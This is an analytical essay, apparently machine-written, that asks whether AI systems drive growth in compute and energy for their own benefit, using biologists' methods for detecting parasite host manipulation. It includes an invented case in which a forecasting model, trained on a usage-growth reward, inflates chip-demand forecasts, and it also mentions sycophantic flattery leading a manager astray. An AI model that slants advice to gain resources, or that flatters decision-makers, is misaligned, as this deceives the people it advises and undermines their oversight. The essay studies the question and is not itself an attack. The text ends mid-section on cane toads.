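# Telling human-driven expansion of compute and energy apart from AI-induced resource acquisition

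## The question and its three possible answers

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on *compute*, or computing capacity, which comes mostly from specialised chips that companies install in data centres and supply with large amounts of electricity. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *Data Insights* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Energy use has risen too. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) compares the power that AI compute was drawing worldwide by the middle of 2026 with New York state's peak use.

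The usual explanation is commercial. Companies want to train larger and more capable models, and more people use them, which takes more chips and power. Ostrovsky explains the rise in energy use this way, and the explanation does not require AI systems to have had any part in the decisions.

There is still reason to ask whether AI systems have played a part in this growth, because they benefit from it, if only in that more copies of them run, and the people who decide on it now take advice from them. The advice comes mostly from large language models, programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and use them to write replies to users. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. More than two-thirds used AI in a typical working week, though only for an hour and a half on average. The sample covers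 business in general, so it is a poor guide to the few firms that buy chips in bulk. The Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026) reports a smaller but more relevant survey of 500 top executives. More than half used AI to inform strategic decisions, which include major investments, but only 17% did so as a standard practice. The same publication describes an Austrian board chair who used a language model to help plan scenarios for a strategic investment.

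Biologists face a similar question about parasites, which are organisms that live in or on another organism, their host, at its expense. Infected hosts often change their behaviour, and some of the changes benefit the parasite. Because a worm or a virus need not want anything, biologists ask whose fitness the new behaviour serves, meaning whose success in passing on genes to later generations, and whether the behaviour evolved for that reason. The question about AI can be asked in the same way, without assuming anything about what AI systems want or feel.

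### Whether AI changed a decision, and why

Two questions are easy to confuse. The *causal question* is whether an AI system's output changed a decision about compute or energy. Answering it means asking whether the same people would have bought fewer chips, or bought them later, if there had been no output or if it had pointed the other way. The *functional question* is whether the influence exists because of the resources it brings the system. An AI system's output may lead its readers to favour more compute for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with what the system gains.

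In biology, natural selection explains the "because", since parasites that changed their hosts in useful ways left more descendants. With AI, the explanation could be a goal, if a system pursues an aim that more compute would serve. It could be selection among systems, if customers and developers keep and copy the versions that attract compute and drop the rest. Or it could be training by reward, in which developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If outputs that led to bigger purchases scored higher, training would make the model produce more of them, whether or not anyone meant it to.

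Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, say that a system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward during training. They add that the system may still not show the behaviour, because the model may have too little data or training to learn it. So a reward that would favour larger orders is not enough to show that the system learned to favour them. One would also want to know whether it stops favouring larger orders when the reward no longer depends on orders.

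A strict definition of *agent* relies on a similar test. In everyday use, an agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and chooses each step based on what has happened so far. On the stricter definition, which Carroll and colleagues take from Kenton and others, an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose a forecasting model inflates its forecasts, and this brings in chips. If the model would change its forecasts when inflating them no longer brought in chips, it is an agent in this sense, at least where chips are concerned. If it would keep inflating them, the inflation has some other cause.

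AI is a cause of AI data centres, since nobody would build them without it, but that settles neither question. A parasite is also a cause of the fever that fights it. *Behavioral Immunity in Insects* (de Roode and Lefèvre, 2012) describes crickets that move to warmer places when infected with the bacterial parasite *Rickettsiella grylli*, and warmth of this kind suppresses a parasite's development. The parasite causes the behaviour and is harmed by it. Everyday speech blurs the point, as when Fatih Birol, head of the International Energy Agency, called AI "still an energy taker" in the IEA news release *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The release otherwise attributes the coming demand to more users and more energy-hungry uses.

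### Human-driven, by-product and resource-directed

De Roode and Lefèvre warn against assuming that an infected animal's odd behaviour is its own defence. The behaviour may instead be an adaptation of the parasite, or it may benefit both. It may also be a side effect of infection that benefits neither, which is called the "boring by-product" hypothesis. The growth of compute has similar rival explanations.

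*Human-driven expansion* means that people add compute and energy to serve their own aims, and no AI system has altered their judgement. Its counterpart in biology is the host's adaptive response, such as the cricket's fever. Expansion is still human-driven if people make a mistake, as when a company misreads the market without any AI influence and ends up with idle chips.

*By-product influence* means that an AI system's output makes people favour more compute, but the output did not come to have this effect because of the resources it brings. The model may have learned from optimistic text, or it may tend to agree with whoever is asking. An accurate forecast that persuades a hesitant board also counts. The biological counterpart is a side effect of infection, such as sluggishness in a sick animal. The side effects that de Roode and Lefèvre describe are of no use to the parasite, whereas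 by-product influence does bring AI systems more compute. The two are still alike in that nothing favoured either effect for its results.

*Resource-directed influence* means that an AI system's output tilts people towards more compute and that the tilt exists because it brings resources, through a goal, a training reward or selection. Its counterpart in biology is *host manipulation*, a change in a host's behaviour that is an adaptation of the parasite and raises the parasite's fitness. For example, horsehair worms must reach water to breed, and a cricket that carries one wanders into the open and ends up in a pond, where the worm leaves it and the cricket often drowns. Biologists dispute how much evidence a case needs before it counts as host manipulation, and they often start from criteria that Robert Poulin proposed.

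Where the difference between by-product and resource-directed influence does not matter, *AI-induced resource acquisition* covers both.

These explanations have to be compared for each decision separately, because the growth of compute is the sum of many decisions, and one explanation may hold for most of them while another holds for a few. An AI system could also slant its output to gain resources without influencing anyone. If a board ignores a slanted forecast and orders chips for its own reasons, the order is human-driven. Finding a resource-seeking model in a laboratory would therefore not by itself explain any purchase.

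### Manipulation in ethics and in biology

Ethicists and biologists mean different things by "manipulation". Ethicists use the word to criticize how someone influences another person. Carroll and colleagues review the main accounts. Susser and co-authors define manipulation as intentional, covert influence that exploits weaknesses in how a person decides, while Noggle's survey of the field includes accounts on which the manipulator bypasses the other person's reason or uses trickery. Covertness is one way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, since people generally know when somebody is trying to persuade them.

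In biology, a change in a host's behaviour counts as manipulation if it evolved as an adaptation of the parasite. It doesn't matter whether the parasite uses a chemical signal, a blocked nerve or a bright colour. The definition also doesn't require unfairness, since a worm cannot treat a cricket unfairly.

Influence can therefore be both resource-directed and open. An AI system might argue for a new data centre, disclose that it would run there, and use only true premises. Few ethicists would call that manipulation, but the influence is resource-directed if the system makes such arguments because they have brought in compute. The reverse is also possible. A chatbot that has learned to flatter because users rate flattering answers highly might flatter a manager into an unwise expansion. That looks much like manipulation in the ethical sense, but it is by-product influence, because users rate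 the flattery highly whatever the manager buys.

Whether the growth is good for people is a separate question from what caused it. Carroll and colleagues note that even influence that works through people's inertia may do good, as when a country makes organ donation the default and registrations rise. Nor can we tell who or what caused a change from who benefits. Males of the beetle *Labidomera clivicollis* mate more when they carry a mite that shortens their lives. De Roode and Lefèvre explain that the extra mating maintains the male's fitness and spreads the mite to more hosts, so both benefit. Similarly, human-driven expansion could be hugely wasteful, and a data centre that exists because of resource-directed influence could be worth its cost.

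### The same chip order under each explanation

An invented example shows how little we can infer from the outcome alone. A company sells online services and runs them on its own chips. It has a standing order for 10,000 new chips a year. In March, an AI system built on a large language model forecasts high customer demand. A week later, the directors read the forecast and raise the order to 20,000.

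Suppose first that humans are driving the expansion. The sales department has already signed contracts that the existing chips cannot serve, and the directors agreed in February that they would have to double the order. They needed only a supporting document for the file, and the forecast gave them one. If it had been low, they would have blamed the software and ordered 20,000 chips anyway.

Now suppose that it is by-product influence. In February the directors are undecided and lean towards 12,000, and the forecast moves them to 20,000. The forecast is high because the model learned to write forecasts from several years of analysts' reports, mostly written during a boom by analysts who expected it to continue. The same model would overstate the demand for delivery vans, and none of the rewards in its training depended on anyone buying chips. A bias of this general kind is plausible. *Research: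 Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), a Harvard Business Review article, describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Those who consulted ChatGPT grew more optimistic, while those who talked to peers became more conservative.

Suppose finally that it is resource-directed influence. The directors again lean towards 12,000, and again the forecast takes them to 20,000. But the supplier of the forecasting system charges by use, and it trained the model partly on a reward for growth in each customer's use over the following year. Customers who received high forecasts bought more chips, ran more copies of the system on them, and so produced higher rewards. No engineer asked for inflated forecasts. Training produced them anyway, and it did so for chips and not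 for vans, because vans do not run software of this kind. (If the supplier had chosen the reward with this result in mind, a human sales plan would stand behind the tilt. The tilt would still exist because of the resources. Carroll and colleagues, who concentrate on manipulation that designers did not intend, hold designers responsible for the safety of their systems in either case.)

In each case, the company orders 20,000 chips at the same price for delivery to the same address, signs the same electricity contract and reports the same spending. The AI system ends up with the same amount of hardware to run on. The minutes record that the directors considered a demand forecast and found it convincing, and even the wording of the forecast could be identical. Interviews would not help much, because directors whom the forecast had swayed would sincerely give customer demand as their reason,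 just as the others would. To tell the cases apart, an investigator would have to find out what the directors would have ordered without the forecast, and what the model would have written if larger orders had never raised its reward.

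## How biologists define host manipulation and its rivals

Several explanations can fit the same outcome in an infected animal, as with the invented chip order. Biologists usually have four to choose from.

### Four explanations for changed behaviour

One explanation is host manipulation, in which the change is an adaptation of the parasite. Many of the best-studied manipulators are worms that grow in one animal and can reproduce only after a second animal eats the first. *Host manipulation by parasites* (Thomas, Poulin and Brodeur, 2010) describes a fluke that spends part of its life in the small crustacean *Gammarus insensibilis* and has to reach a water bird. Infected crustaceans move towards the light and away from the bottom, and when something disturbs the water, as a wading bird might, they swim at the surface. Each habit makes a bird more likely to eat them. *Adaptive host responses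 to infection can resemble parasitic manipulation* (Jensen, Weidner and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter definition in which the change must also harm the host, which would exclude cases where both sides gain.

The change may instead be an adaptation of the host, as the cricket's fever is. Some bumblebees that carry the larva of a conopid fly cool themselves by spending the night outside in the cold instead of in the warm hive. de Roode and Lefèvre report choice experiments in which the cold made the larva less likely to develop and the bees more likely to survive.

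In *host compensation*, another kind of host adaptation, an infected animal changes its behaviour or growth to make up for some of the harm of infection, rather than fighting the parasite. An animal that will soon be sterile, for instance, benefits from breeding early. *Fecundity compensation and tolerance to a sterilizing pathogen in Daphnia* reports this in water fleas. In four of the six genotypes studied, animals infected with a sterilising parasite had on average between 1 and 3.5 more offspring in their first clutch than uninfected animals of the same genotype.

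Even a host that is certain to die can respond adaptively. Some wasps lay their eggs in aphids, and the larva kills the aphid and leaves a dry shell. *A Parasitoid of Aphids Manipulates Host Mummification Site, With Effects on Survival* (2026) considers whether a change in the dying aphid's behaviour could be the aphid's own adaptation. The aphid can no longer reproduce, but its colony often consists of its clones, and it could protect them from the wasp that will emerge by moving away.

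A third possibility is a side effect, which is an adaptation of neither host nor parasite. Monarch butterflies that carry the single-celled parasite *Ophryocystis elektroscirrha* fly less well, and de Roode and Lefèvre note that the long migration weeds out infected butterflies. Weak flight is bad for the butterfly and probably just as bad for the parasite, which is lost with its host.

The last explanation is *passive manipulation*, in which infection triggers a response the host already had, and the parasite happens to benefit. Starks (2026) argues in *Zombies without puppeteers* that this may be what happens when the insect parasite *Xenos vesparum* infects the paper wasp *Polistes dominula*. Infected workers become sluggish, abandon their nests and gather in groups, where the parasite mates. The workers survive the winter and join established colonies in spring, where the parasite can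 infect the brood. Some uninfected females also leave their nests early, gather, overwinter and later take over or adopt nests that others founded. The parasite may only need to trigger this kind of behaviour in a worker that would otherwise have stayed at its nest. Passive manipulation resembles by-product influence more closely than an ordinary side effect does, because the parasite benefits.

### Poulin's four criteria

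Robert Poulin, a parasitologist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, complained in 1995 that researchers were classifying changes in behaviour as adaptations based on intuition. He proposed four criteria: the change should be complex, it should show signs of purposive design, it should preferably have arisen independently in several lineages, and researchers should have shown that it increases fitness. The criteria apply to both host and parasite adaptations.

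Biologists use complexity to rule out the general effects of illness or hunger. A sick animal may move less and a hungry one may move more, and neither change needs a special explanation. The behaviour of a cricket infected with a horsehair worm is harder to explain this way. According to Thomas and colleagues, the cricket first wanders erratically, which makes it more likely to come across water, and it enters the water only about a week later.

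"Purposive design" means a close fit between a change and its supposed function, of the kind that natural selection produces without a designer. The term excludes benefits that arise by luck. The thorny-headed worm *Polymorphus minutus* lives in a small crustacean and needs a water bird to eat it. Infected crustaceans are easier for birds to catch, but they swim up to 35% faster when fleeing a predatory crustacean that is of no use to the worm. If the worm merely weakened its host, both predators would find it easier to catch. Biologists look at this kind of *specificity*, meaning how narrowly a change fits the interests of the suspected manipulator. A forecasting model that exaggerated the demand for chips but not for delivery vans would also show this kind of specificity.

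The criterion of independent origin guards against coincidence. Related parasites may affect their hosts in the same way only because they inherited the trait from one ancestor, so a dozen related species may amount to a single piece of evidence. Similar effects are stronger evidence when they occur in unrelated parasites with similar life cycles. This evidence has improved since 1995. Hafer‐Hahmann (2026), in *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites*, combined 207 studies of parasitic worms that pass from prey to predator. Relatedness among the parasites explained only 0.3% of the variation in their effects, which fits repeated independent origins.

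Because manipulation must increase the parasite's fitness, a plausible story about how a trait might help the parasite is not enough. Some thorny-headed worms give their crustacean hosts a yellow-orange spot that looks likely to attract predators. Thomas and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kaldonski and co-authors painted the spot on uninfected animals, covered it with brown paint on infected ones, and found no evidence that the colour helped trout to catch them.

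A few of the published cases Poulin surveyed were spectacularly complex and fitted their presumed function extremely well. But most were simple increases or decreases in something the animal did before infection, and few met more than two of the criteria. Researchers had usually not shown any gain in fitness. Poulin and Maure (2015), in *Host Manipulation by Parasites*, found much the same gap twenty years later. Researchers had studied 138 combinations of host and parasitic worm for manipulation, but had tested whether predators caught more of the infected animals in only 26.

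Even a successful test of this kind would not prove active manipulation, because a parasite can also gain from passive manipulation or from something the host does for its own benefit, as a mite does when its beetle host mates more.

### A host that grows without any manipulation

Jensen and colleagues built a mathematical model to find out how much apparent manipulation might be something the host does for its own benefit. The model follows a young fish week by week to adulthood. Each week, the fish adjusts three sets of hormones in response to its length, its energy store and the food around it. One set controls appetite, another controls growth, and the third controls how fast the fish uses energy and how much oxygen it can take up. For every combination of length, energy store and food supply, the researchers computed the hormone levels that give the fish the best chance of reaching adulthood.

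In simplified form, the energy budget is:

energy next week = energy now + food eaten − growth − running costs − parasite's share

The fish's ongoing energy use includes digestion and finding food. The parasite's share is *k* times the fish's basic metabolic rate, where *k* ranges from 0 for an uninfected fish to 0.75 for a heavily infected one.

A fish's chance of surviving a week is *e*^(−*M*/52), where *M* is its yearly death rate, and the chance drops further if the fish runs short of stored energy. *M* is the sum of five terms. The first is a small constant. The second falls as the fish gets longer, because fewer predators can eat a large fish. The third rises with the time the fish spends looking for food. The fourth rises with the share of its oxygen supply already in use, since it needs spare oxygen to escape. The fifth is an extra penalty for looking for food while short of spare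 oxygen. Eating therefore helps the fish grow and maintain its energy stores, but looking for food raises its risk of death.

Jensen and colleagues added only one thing to their earlier model of healthy fish, a parasite that takes a share of the fish's energy. The parasite sends no signal, does not act on the fish's hormones and has no direct effect on behaviour or survival. The fish cannot get rid of the parasite and can only adjust its own hormones to the loss of energy.

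The best response was to raise levels of the appetite and metabolic hormones. Infected fish put more effort into finding food to make up for the energy the parasite took, and the more it took, the harder they searched. Where food was plentiful or moderately available, the best response also included more growth hormone, and infected fish grew faster than uninfected ones, built up larger reserves for their length and were at greater risk of being eaten. Biologists who saw an infected fish grow unusually large and behave recklessly might well suspect manipulation, even though the model includes none.

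Jensen and colleagues then estimated how these responses would affect the parasite, which they had not optimised. For a parasite that still needs its host alive, they multiplied its weekly energy gain by the host's chance of survival, and the result was highest when the parasite took an intermediate share. A parasite ready to move into a predator benefits when a predator eats its host, and its expected transmission rate kept rising with the share it took. These are rough measures of fitness, but they indicate that the parasite can benefit from behaviour that is also best for the host.

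The model therefore undermines any claim that rests only on the host expanding and the guest gaining. Both manipulation and a host making the best of its situation would produce that pattern, so it gives no reason to prefer one explanation to the other. The same applies when a company adopts AI systems, buys more chips and ends up running more copies of those systems.

The fish's response did depend on the food supply, which may be more informative. Where food was scarce, heavily infected fish still took greater risks but grew more slowly than the others and had little chance of surviving. Jensen and colleagues point to a similar contrast in real sticklebacks infected with the tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus*. In a laboratory with unlimited food, infected sticklebacks grew faster and had up to 17% more liver reserves, whereas studies under natural conditions found reduced growth. A response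 that varies with the host's energy budget is only weak evidence of compensation, because a manipulated host would also struggle to grow without food.

A model can show that a pattern could arise without manipulation, but it cannot show that manipulation is absent from any real animal. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge this, and regard it as beyond doubt that some fungi manipulate ants into spreading their spores. They also suggest that the two explanations can combine. A parasite could take a moderate share of the host's resources while it is immature and a larger one when it is ready to move on. The host would then take greater risks just when it suits the parasite, though only in response to hunger. This weakens a common argument for manipulation, that the host's behaviour changes when the parasite becomes infective.

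### Passive manipulation as the null hypothesis

Starks argues that biologists should treat passive manipulation as the null hypothesis for the infected wasps, keeping that explanation until the evidence forces them to give it up, and that they should be similarly cautious elsewhere. He takes the idea from Morgan's Canon, the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan's 1894 rule against explaining an animal's action by a higher mental faculty when a lower one is enough. Starks applies the rule to mechanisms. In *active manipulation*, the parasite directs the host's behaviour by producing a specific signal that biologists call a *manipulation factor*, which might be a hormone or a substance that acts on the nerves. Passive manipulation requires only that the host already has a response, that the parasite is in a position to trigger it, and that the parasite gets some benefit when it does.

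The main evidence from the wasps is that uninfected females also show the parts of the behaviour. Gene activity in the brains of infected workers shifts towards the pattern of future queens, so the infected state resembles one that the species can already produce. Starks also observed that a sterile nylon implant was enough to make some workers leave their nests.

Starks accepts that no one has seen a single uninfected wasp go through the whole sequence, from deserting its nest to joining another in spring. But he thinks that because the parts ordinarily occur in uninfected wasps, the burden of proof falls on those who believe in active control. This seems right, but choosing passive manipulation as the null hypothesis only sets a starting point and does not make it more likely to be true. If biologists have hardly looked for a signal from the parasite, their failure to find one is only weak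 evidence that none exists.

A more serious complication is that passive manipulation may turn into active manipulation. A parasite might at first benefit from a response that any injury would provoke. Parasites that happen to trigger the response more strongly or for longer will leave more descendants, so selection can gradually refine the effect. Starks himself suggests that active manipulation may have begun this way, and Thomas and colleagues describe the same route.

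Starks's distinction is about mechanism, while the difference between by-product and resource-directed influence is about function. A parasite may rely entirely on its host's existing responses and still have evolved to provoke them. Thomas and colleagues would count a host's response as part of the manipulation only if parasites maintain it because it helps their transmission. Likewise, by-product influence could become resource-directed if an optimistic slant entered a model by accident but persisted because it brought in resources.

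Starks also suggests that the amount of infection could help tell the mechanisms apart. With a passive trigger, more parasites should add little once the response has begun, while active manipulation might grow stronger with each additional parasite. He warns that neither prediction is certain, and the evidence on compensation also shows that a graded response can come from the host. The water fleas compensated more when they received a higher dose of the parasite, and the model fish foraged more when the parasite took more energy.

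### Why published effects shrank

Biologists have also had to ask whether the published evidence exaggerates manipulation. The idea of manipulation took hold after Holmes and Bethel published an influential paper on it in 1972, and critics began to press other explanations in the late 1980s. In *Manipulation of host behaviour by parasites* (2000), Poulin examined how the reported effects had changed over that period. He collected 137 comparisons between infected and uninfected animals from 30 studies and expressed the differences in standard deviations to make them comparable.

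Effects tended to be smaller in later publications, with a rank correlation of −0.319 (−1 would be a perfectly steady decline and 1 a perfectly steady rise). Poulin then divided the comparisons by whether the parasite stood to benefit. In 107 of them, the parasite needed a predator to eat its host, and the correlation was −0.385. In the other 30, the parasite had no obvious use for the change in behaviour, and the correlation was −0.158, which was not statistically significant. The contrast is only suggestive, because 30 comparisons are too few to rule out a similar decline in the second group.

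Publication bias could explain this. While an idea is fashionable, researchers may hesitate to submit weak results and editors may be reluctant to publish them. Once critics have made exceptions interesting, weak results become easier to publish. This would explain why reported effects declined in studies that set out to test manipulation but not in those that only described the effects of infection. It would also fit the fact that the smallest published effects shrank over the years.

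Biologists may also have started with the most striking parasites. Early studies concentrated on thorny-headed worms, which have unusually strong effects on their hosts, so later work on other parasites was likely to find smaller effects. Poulin thought this the best explanation for a decline in a second set of data, 14 estimates of how much infection increased the chance that a predator would catch the host. Five of the first six estimates came from thorny-headed worms, but only one of the remaining eight did. All 14 were statistically significant, so a reluctance to publish non-significant results could not explain the decline. However, the choice of parasite cannot fully explain the decline in effects on behaviour, because those effects declined among thorny-headed worms too.

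Poulin also considered whether researchers had become more rigorous or had begun to look for subtler effects. Sample size, his only measure of rigor, did not increase significantly over time. Declines of this kind also occur outside research on parasites. *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude (Type M)* found significant declines in 13 of 87 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) in ecology and evolutionary biology.

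Early reports about AI systems that influence purchases could also overstate the effect, because people will notice and publish the most dramatic cases first. The size of an effect is also a poor guide to its cause. Poulin found in an earlier analysis that the parasites that changed host behaviour the most were those that did not appear to benefit from the change.

The decline seems to have stopped since then. Hafer‐Hahmann found no overall fall in effects with year of publication across 1,635 observations. Parasites ready to infect their next host made their current hosts' behaviour riskier by about 0.7 standard deviations, while immature ones had no clear effect. Parasites therefore do change their hosts' behaviour in ways that help them reach the next host. But less precise studies still reported larger effects, a typical sign of publication bias, so the average change is probably smaller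 than published studies report. Hafer‐Hahmann included any change that could plausibly help the parasite, because biologists still disagree about how to separate manipulation from side effects.

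## Biological experiments that separate manipulation from host response

If infected wild animals are bolder than uninfected ones, biologists cannot tell whether the infection or the boldness came first, because bold animals may pick up more parasites. *Conflicts over host manipulation between different parasites and pathogens* points out that experimentally infecting animals solves this problem. But such an experiment shows only that infection causes the change, which could be due to a fever, a side effect or manipulation by the parasite. Telling these apart takes a more precise intervention.

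### Deleting a gene and putting it back

Baculoviruses are a family of viruses that infect insects. Caterpillars infected with some baculoviruses climb to the top of a plant shortly before they die. Their bodies then liquefy, and rain helps spread the virus over leaves that other caterpillars eat. Healthy gypsy moth caterpillars, by contrast, spend the day hiding in bark crevices or on the soil, where birds are less likely to catch them.

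In *A Gene for an Extended Phenotype* (2011), Hoover, Grove and colleagues tested whether the viral gene *egt* causes infected caterpillars to climb. The gene encodes an enzyme that disables the caterpillar's moulting hormone by attaching a sugar to it. The researchers used two natural strains of the virus, two in which a foreign gene disrupted *egt*, and two in which a restored copy of *egt* replaced the foreign gene. Each caterpillar lived in a tall bottle with food at the bottom and a screen to climb on.

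Caterpillars died high in the bottle if the virus had a working copy of *egt* and low in the bottle if it did not. Restoring *egt* to viruses that lacked it brought the climbing back, which would not have happened if the genetic engineering had stopped the climbing by accidentally damaging another part of the virus. Hoover and colleagues concluded that *egt* was responsible for manipulating the caterpillars. They also mentioned a less direct possibility, that the low hormone level keeps infected caterpillars well enough to continue looking for leaves until late in the infection.

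In *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour*, Han, van Houte and colleagues (2015) found evidence that *egt* plays an indirect role in another moth, the beet armyworm, which has its own baculovirus. Larvae with the natural virus stayed near the bottom of a 12-centimetre jar for about 52 hours and then climbed. They died higher up, the first at 67 hours. Larvae with a virus that lacked *egt* died low down, and restoring the gene restored the climbing. The researchers also made a virus that lacked only the gene's start signal, so that infected cells still copied the gene into RNA but could not make the normal enzyme. Those larvae did not climb either, which suggests that the climbing depends on the enzyme rather than on the RNA or a neighbouring gene.

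So far this matches the result in gypsy moths. But almost all the larvae with the deletion virus had died by 52 hours, before the others began to climb. In a separate survival test, larvae lived about 65 hours on average with the deletion virus and 74 hours with the natural one. Han and colleagues therefore think that *egt* keeps larvae alive long enough to climb, and that the virus probably needs other genes to make them climb.

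A gene can be necessary for a behaviour without directing it, just as a car needs fuel to turn left but the fuel doesn't determine which way it turns. Likewise, if a company bought fewer chips after it switched off an AI system, that would not show that the system had been pushing the company to buy them. In the armyworm experiments, early death fully explains the result only because larvae died sooner in the climbing test than in the survival test. A larva that lived for 65 hours would have had about 13 hours in which to climb.

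Han and colleagues also offer a different explanation for the gypsy moths, whose caterpillars feed in the treetops and move down to moult. The enzyme blocks moulting, so caterpillars infected with a virus without the enzyme may have gone down to moult and died there. This fits Hoover and colleagues' observation that all the infected caterpillars behaved alike until late in the infection, when those infected with virus that had a disrupted *egt* returned to the bottom of the bottle. Deleting *egt* from a third baculovirus made no difference, and larvae still died high up.

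Even if *egt* did steer the climbing, that would not show that it evolved to do so. The enzyme blocks moulting and so keeps the larva eating, which may produce more virus. Natural selection could have maintained the gene for that benefit alone, with the climbing as a by-product. Hamblin and Tanaka (2013), in *Behavioural manipulation of insect hosts by Baculoviridae*, call accounts of how the climbing evolved speculative. They add that climbing might even harm a virus that did not also liquefy its host, since birds can find caterpillars more easily in the open. The experiments in bottles and jars measured where larvae died, but not how many other caterpillars the virus later infected.

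### Checking whether the change fits the parasite's needs

*Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that reproduces sexually only in cats and forms long-lasting cysts in the brains of mice and rats. Infected rodents often lose their inborn fear of the smell of cats. If this is an adaptation that helps the parasite get into cats, we might expect infected rodents to remain afraid of other predators.

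*Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii* (Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues, 2020) found that infection reduced mice's fear in general, not their fear of cats in particular. When bobcat urine was the only predator smell, infected mice were attracted to it, which by itself would have seemed to confirm that the parasite targets fear of cats. The researchers then let mice choose among four chambers containing bobcat urine, fox urine, guinea pig urine and the mouse's own bedding. Infected mice spent more time than uninfected ones with the smells of fox and guinea pig, but showed no particular attraction to bobcat. In another test, the researchers placed an anaesthetised rat, which mice treat as a predator, outside a hideaway. Uninfected mice stayed inside, while infected ones were more willing to come out. Infected mice also explored more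 and readily touched a human hand.

The changes were larger in mice with more cysts. These mice spent less time with their own bedding and more time with the smells of fox and guinea pig, but not with the smell of bobcat. Signs of inflammation also increased with the number of cysts. Boillat and colleagues suspect that inflammation plays a major part in the changes and that the parasite does not target a particular brain circuit. *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection* (Tong, Pavey and colleagues, 2021), a review that discusses their work, adds that an anti-inflammatory drug reduces the behavioural effects.

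Boillat and colleagues also tested whether proteins that the parasite exports into host cells cause the change. Mice infected with mutants that could not export these proteins behaved normally or nearly so, but these mutants also formed few cysts. Another mutant, which could export proteins but formed few cysts, had little effect on behaviour either. The researchers therefore could not tell whether the first mutants had little effect because the proteins were missing, which would suggest a signal from the parasite, or because the mice had fewer parasites.

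An earlier experiment is hard to explain by cysts and continuing inflammation. In *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion*, Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013) infected mice with two strains that cause milder disease, using ten mice per group. Uninfected mice avoided a dish of bobcat urine. Infected mice did not, without exception, at three weeks, two months and four months after infection. After the last test, the mice infected with one of the strains had no detectable parasites or continuing inflammation in their brains, so an earlier change must have lasted. Brief inflammation could still have caused that change, since the strain did bring immune cells into the brain in the first weeks.

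Ingram and colleagues used only one comparison smell, rabbit urine, and infected and uninfected mice reacted to it alike. This makes it unlikely that infected mice had stopped reacting normally to smells in general. But a rabbit is not a predator, so the experiment cannot show whether infected mice would still have feared a predator such as a fox.

Tong and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in parasite strain and kind of rodent. In their account, milder infections, particularly in rats, cause a narrow loss of fear of cats, while virulent strains in inbred mice cause more sickness and broader changes. This is plausible but does not fit every result neatly. Boillat and colleagues used a strain from the lineage that Tong and colleagues call less virulent, although Ingram and colleagues note that this lineage produces many cysts in mice.

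A broad loss of fear could also be an adaptation. *Toxoplasma* can pass between animals that eat one another without ever reaching a cat, so Boillat and colleagues argue that it would benefit from mice that are less cautious in general. But they also mention a gut parasite, *Eimeria vermiformis*, that makes mice less wary of predators even though it completes its life cycle in a single host. A broad change therefore doesn't show whether the parasite is manipulating its host, though a narrow one is good evidence that it is. Knowing whether cats eat infected rodents more often than uninfected ones would help, but Tong and colleagues reported that nobody knew.

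Biologists can also test specificity by comparing two parasites in the same host. Reinmann, Vorburger and Hafer-Hahmann (2026), in *A Parasitoid of Aphids Manipulates Host Mummification Site*, did this with aphids on 36 bean plants. They exposed the aphids on a third of the plants to the wasp *Aphelinus chaonia*, those on another third to *Lysiphlebus fabarum*, and the rest to no wasps. The larvae of both wasps kill aphids from the inside. Before dying, aphids with *A. chaonia* more often left the plant or moved into the narrow gap where a leaf joins the stem. Aphids with *L. fabarum* mostly died on the stem or the undersides of leaves. A wasp larva inside an aphid is therefore not enough to produce the behaviour.

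The benefit to the wasp was less clear. The researchers expected the gap to protect the developing wasp from other wasps that attack it, but found no such effect. In a field test, wasps on the stem were less likely to survive than wasps elsewhere on the plant, so moving off the stem may help for some other reason.

### Replacing the parasite with a dummy

If a lifeless object produces the same behaviour as a parasite, the behaviour does not require a signal from the parasite. The nylon implants that Starks describes came from a project to measure how much energy a paper wasp spends fighting a parasite. The researchers inserted 2-millimetre pieces of sterile nylon thread into the abdomens of workers to imitate a female *Xenos vesparum* sticking out of her host. They expected the wasps to use more energy, but the wasps tended to use less. In a field enclosure, 6 of 13 workers with implants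 deserted their nests, compared with 1 of 13 controls.

This was a pilot study, and Starks recovered its results from an archive. The desertion counts survive in a spreadsheet, but only figures and notes remain for the energy measurements. The archive lists a p-value of 0.041 for the difference in desertion but lacks the file showing how the researchers calculated it. A two-sided Fisher's exact test on the same counts gives about 0.07, though it ignores that the wasps came in pairs from the same nests. The difference could therefore be due to chance.

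The controls were anaesthetised and handled but not wounded, so either the injury or the lasting presence of a foreign object could have made the wasps leave. Starks suggests comparing a retained implant with a puncture alone, and placing implants in different parts of the abdomen. He also suggests giving wasps extracts from the parasite without an implant, to test for a chemical signal.

Nylon does not feed, grow or secrete anything. The pilot covered only the start of the behaviour, not the later gathering and overwintering. At most, the implants show that a wasp can begin to behave like an infected one without any signal from a parasite. A parasite might still produce a signal that strengthens or prolongs the response.

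### Removing the parasite

Researchers can find out whether a change depends on parasites that are still present by curing some infected animals and not others. *Survival of the feces* (Finnerty, Shine and Brown, 2018) reports such an experiment on cane toads in northern Australia. The toads carry a lungworm whose larvae leave in the toads' droppings and need moist soil to survive and infect another toad. In the laboratory, the researchers gave either a deworming drug or a harmless solution to 24 infected and 25 uninfected toads. They included uninfected toads to check whether the drug itself affected behaviour, and it generally did not.

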